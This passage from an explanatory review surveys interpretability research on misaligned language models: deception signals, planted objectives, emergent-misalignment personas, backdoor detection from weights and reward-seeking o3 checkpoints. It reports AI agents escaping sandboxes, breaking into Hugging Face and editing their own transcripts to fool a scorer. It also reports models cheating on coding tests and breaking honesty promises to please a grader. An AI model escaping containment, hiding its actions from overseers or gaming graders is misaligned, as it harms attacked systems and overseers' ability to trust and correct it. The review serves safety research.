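These readings are useful because they help locate the moment when something goes wrong. With the invented bug, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. But the word's meaning depends on the case. In the blackmail test, "fake" refers to the situation, and with the search results it refers to what somebody else has written. Only with the bug, where it refers to what the model itself is about to do, would it be a sign of dishonesty.

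An input trace could help here. If "fake" gets its input from odd details in an email, the model is probably assessing its surroundings, whereas input from features for inserting a bug would make it more likely that the model is representing its own plan. The researchers settled such questions by reading the transcripts and using their judgement. For example, they attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. This is plausible, but the audit doesn't trace the input to "hiding".

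The same paper also examined models with planted behaviours. In the model from Marks and colleagues, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of answers, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective, and the older logit lens didn't reveal them either. These results agree with the attribution graphs, in which the bias features were active in every chat. Because the two methods use different tools on the same kind of model, their agreement makes it less likely that the link is an artifact of the transcoder.

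The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary requests for code, half of which didn't mention tests or evaluation, and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens readings. These words were common when the answer began with "I", while a normal model showed essentially none. One example was a request for a function that checks credit card numbers, which involved nothing to cheat on. On prompts that weren't about code, the J-lens showed no sign of the problem.

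These words may not represent an intention to deceive. They were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. At that stage, the readings might show a concept the model associated with the assistant, rather than a goal it acted on.

The paper does give some evidence that later layers use what the J-lens reads. The researchers fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the directions that the J-lens associates with words produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The output vectors of individual neurons produced outputs no larger than random directions did. This suggests that MLP layers respond especially strongly to concepts that the model could put into words, although the test leaves out everything else that a real residual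 stream contains.

Most of the stream lies outside these directions, which account for at most about 10% of its variance beyond what random directions explain. The researchers warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not involve these directions. The habit of recommending chocolate may be a small example. Its strongest paths went directly from recipe features to the answer, so an auditor who looked only for a motive could miss it.

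### An incident without any internal evidence

Researchers plant goals and stage tests as practice for real incidents. In at least one serious incident, the investigators seem to have had no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines how the investigators worked out what had happened.

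Researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed.

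The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't occur in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found the same in OpenAI's 51-page report. METR couldn't query the main model afterwards. Henry concludes that the model seemed uninterpretable because nobody had examined its internals. This conclusion may be too optimistic about the tools. The agents acted over long periods, so tracing one token would have explained only a small part of their behavior, and Henry acknowledges that methods for such cases are immature.

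### Why interpretability teams changed their priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this aim changed substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and do basic research on how models think and generalise.

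One reason to study models' internal computation is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is the need to explain real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. The J-lens is suited to the first question. The second is about inputs, so tracing still has a place under the new priorities, even if it only has to identify a sentence in the prompt and not every neuron on the way.

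Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers directly important for AI going well. It also wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in print for the more ambitious programme, something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. Such a scan is attractive because researchers wouldn't have to guess the problem beforehand.

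Lindsey and colleagues made a more detailed version of this argument in 2025. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with something as simple as a linear probe. Finding the right hypothesis is harder, and Lindsey and colleagues expect it to become more difficult as models become more capable. Attribution graphs can suggest mechanisms that nobody had thought of. When a graph works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

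The argument for a complete decomposition is strongest for goals that nobody planted, because an auditor won't know which words or features to look for. But it holds only if researchers can achieve such a decomposition, and on most prompts the graphs didn't give satisfying insight. The J-lens also lets researchers look without a hypothesis, though it can only find things that correspond to a word. Dangerous behaviour is already occurring in deployed systems, so it seems reasonable to use the J-lens first, because it is faster, and save detailed tracing for ambiguous readings, such as when "fake" could describe either the world or the model's own plan.

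## Comparing a model before and after training changes it

Attribution graphs and the J-lens describe a model at one moment, so they can't show how the model acquired a goal. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, thought that fine-tuning had linked the chat format to the concept of reward-model biases. The direct test is whether the link was missing before fine-tuning.

### Old concepts with new inputs

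Training can give a model a concept it lacked, or it can make an existing concept active in new situations. Take the made-up airline again. Suppose that one neuron's output vector represents the airline, and that the neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 3 on the airline's name. Fine-tuning changes only its weight on the chat format, from 0 to 2. If each input has a value of 1 when present, the neuron's activations are:

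| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| News story about the airline | 2 | 2 |
| Chat about the airline | 2 | 4 |
| Chat about cooking | 0 | 1 |
| Cookery book | 0 | 0 |

The neuron writes the same vector in both models. A researcher who looked only for directions that are new in the later model would find nothing, even though the airline feature is now active in every chat. Comparing the two models' activations on the same texts would reveal the change only if the texts included chats, because the models look identical on news stories.

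Comparing the neuron's weights before and after training could also miss the cause. An earlier layer might start writing the direction for the airline's name in every chat. The neuron would then fire on the cooking question even though its weights hadn't changed, and the researcher would have to trace its inputs back to the layer that did change.

### A persona behind bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with other narrow data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad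 car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

To find out what had changed inside, the researchers compared the models in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text.
2. They applied it to the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased the most.
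3. They steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the stream at every token. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
4. They read the texts that most activate the features with the largest effects.

This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", fires in pretraining text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others involve sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

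Adding the toxic persona feature's vector to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting the vector from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in the feature's activation separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, including some malicious ones. In their explanation, training on bad car advice strengthens a character that makes such advice more likely, and this also brings out the character's other behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers, which supports this explanation. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the training probably drew on something the model already had.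 Some of the o3-mini models trained this way referred to personas such as "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours matched the effect of any single feature.

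These experiments show when the features are active and how they affect the answers. They don't trace the features' inputs, so they don't explain why a harmless question about money would activate the toxic persona feature in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. Wang and colleagues write that circuit-level work may be needed to understand how the features interact with each other and with the model's inputs. De-embeddings may not help much, because the tokens on which these features fire have no obvious connection to the concept.

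### Was the persona there already?

The researchers trained the SAE on pretraining text because they expected the important concepts to come from it. That choice partly determines the answer, as it did in the graphs of the model with the planted goal, because any new feature could only have appeared through older ones or in the SAE's error.

The steering experiment is better evidence of reuse. The original GPT-4o had not been trained on the bad advice, but adding the toxic persona's vector was enough to make it misaligned. Its later layers must already have responded to that direction in roughly the way needed to produce misaligned answers.

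A related problem is that researchers who start from a misaligned model may find a direction that describes the misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracted its persona subspace before fine-tuning any misaligned model. It then compared interventions on that subspace with interventions on random subspaces of the same rank, since disturbing any subspace of that size might change a model's behaviour.

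In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such features come from. They compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training and again found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. They then attributed the features to documents in a one-million-document sample of an open pretraining corpus. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency recurred in those documents.

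This traces a feature to training data instead of to the earlier features that activate it, and makes it more plausible that stories about fictional characters created the features. To show that they did, someone would have to train a model without those stories.

Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Wang and colleagues had ranked features by how much their activation increased, so these would fall at the bottom of the list. These features matter too, according to *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a later post from Wang and colleagues' company, OpenAI. Tracing the toxic persona's inputs might therefore require looking for inhibition that disappeared during fine-tuning, as well as new connections.

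### Neurons and weight changes

Neurons are easier to compare than SAE features because a neuron keeps the same position in the network. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is still neuron 2760 after fine-tuning, so researchers can match the two versions without training a dictionary.

Shone and Dunlap use this in their comparison of fine-tuned models with base models, which covers three kinds of planted behaviour:

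- backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears
- emergent misalignment
- subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from apparently unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers

They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This usefully supports the persona results because it doesn't depend on an SAE that can only express old concepts. However, researchers planted one behaviour in these models, and a longer, more varied training run has more opportunity to create new functions.

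Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by combining the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings of their output vectors. These neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The auditing methods start from the weights, and the neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviour, which is harder than explaining a behaviour the auditor has already seen.

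Another way to use the weights is to subtract one model from the other. A singular value decomposition splits the change in any weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is an input direction that now has a different effect, $u_i$ is the direction in which the output changes, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. For the airline neuron, the change in the input matrix has only one piece, whose $v$ is the direction for the chat format and whose $u$ picks out the neuron. The decomposition therefore identifies the new input without the need to run any text through the model.

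*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the largest of these pieces to find behaviours that fine-tuning added. The paper points out that methods based on activations can detect only behaviours that appear in the chosen dataset, and that developers often release a model's weights but not its training data. By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone.

Real changes are less tidy than the airline example. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a fixed script condenses the weight change into one page, and a language model looks for a backdoor using that page, a short brief and six example tasks. In three updates used to develop the method, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP output matrix in a typical layer. Across a larger set of 17 backdoored updates, the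 strongest directions showed both the word the backdoor replaced and its substitute in only 10 cases. The page therefore also includes a table based on the whole change to the last MLP layer.

The strongest directions may also say little about the trigger, which early layers might recognise in the same obscure way as an athlete's name.

With enough checkpoints, researchers can watch a planted trait develop. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) followed student models over their first 1,000 training steps. A system prompt gave the teacher model a trait, and the student trained on number sequences the teacher produced. The student's activations became steadily more aligned with the teacher's steering vector for the trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt instead, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

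The paper concludes that fine-tuning installs a single direction in the student. That direction may not have been new to the model, since a prompt alone gave the teacher the trait. The researchers also knew what to measure at each step because they already had the teacher's vector, which nobody would have in advance for an unplanned goal.

### From word endings to grammar

Pretraining changes a model far more than a short fine-tuning run does, so a dictionary trained on one checkpoint may not suit another. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because even SAEs for the same model find different features from different random starts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

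$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation vector at checkpoint $c$ and $\hat{x}_c$ is its reconstruction. Each feature has one activation shared by all checkpoints but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. If its decoder vector is close to zero at one checkpoint, the feature contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction there.

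Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. They studied how the models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), the change in the model's preference for the right verb if the feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

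$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. The features kept changing. These are some of the shares after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
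| The word piece "ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in science | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Lexical features generally appear before features for whole grammatical classes. Some of the class features appear only after accuracy has levelled off, so behavioural tests alone can miss changes in how a model does a task.

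BLOOM, a multilingual model, shows a similar trend across languages. After 6 billion tokens it had a separate detector for the main verb in English, and later it had more features that work in several languages. But the order isn't strict. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages was about equally important at all three checkpoints. The overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at 55 billion tokens, then peaked at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets.

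This resembles the usual order within a finished model, where lexical features dominate the early layers. Bayazit and colleagues didn't test whether training built the feature for plural nouns out of the detectors for word endings. They studied only the middle layer, so a word-piece detector that loses importance there may still be active in an earlier layer. They acknowledge that their labels are partly subjective, that early features are the hardest to interpret and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee causal effects. They suggest following whole circuits through training, which would show whether the later features take the earlier ones as inputs.

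Crosscoders have particular difficulty with old concepts that gain new inputs. On the chat about cooking, the airline feature should be active in the later model and inactive in the earlier one, but a crosscoder gives a feature the same activation for both models. It would need a second feature that fires on chats and has a decoder vector of zero for the earlier model. This second feature would look like a new concept created by training. To recognise the reuse, a researcher would have to notice that its decoder vector for the later model points in the same direction as the airline feature's.

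### Siding with the grader

The clearest evidence of something like a goal growing stronger during a major training run is behavioural. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model with either aim behaves the same way.

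To separate the two, they made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewards completing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

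| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without documents as with documents saying the grader rewards completion. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on what it believed would be rewarded.

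A broader test used harmless preferences, such as whether code should contain for-loops or list comprehensions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their choices changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that they were simply better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

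Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking partly by a model's internals, since a reward-seeker must represent its grader and act on its beliefs about the grader. Their o3 results come from actions and written reasoning, not from features or neurons. However, their evidence from existing models also includes reasoning about graders that researchers could recover only from internal activations. Such evidence can show that a model represents its grader, but a trace would also have to show what activates that representation and how this changed during training.

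The fine-tuning studies suggest that such a trace might find an existing concept with new connections. Pretraining text often discusses teachers, examiners and tests, so the early checkpoint probably already has a concept of a grader. Reinforcement learning could have connected this concept to ordinary coding tasks and to the decision about whether to keep a promise. A search for new features would then miss the change, so researchers would have to compare the inputs and effects of the same feature at both checkpoints.

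The early checkpoint already shows a difference of 16 points, so a comparison that starts there could miss the beginning of the change. OpenAI could instead use the model from before reinforcement learning as the baseline. Because o3's weights aren't public, outside researchers can't do this, but they could run a smaller version of the experiment on gpt-oss-120b.

A long training run also changes much more than the model's attitude to graders. Wang and colleagues warn that their case was relatively easy because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and the behaviour was obvious. Their SAE might not fit a model after more extensive training. Even when they used only the training data and not the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that increased most. But they still needed the test to identify which features caused the behaviour.

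Knowing which feature to monitor can give an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

For the grader, the two copies of the late checkpoint would be a good place to look for that feature. They started from the same weights and were trained on closely matched documents, so most of what reinforcement learning taught o3 about coding should be the same in both. Researchers could look for features that differ between the copies on the promise-breaking tasks, then test which ones change the decision. They could trace those features' inputs in the late checkpoint and check whether the same connections exist in the early one.
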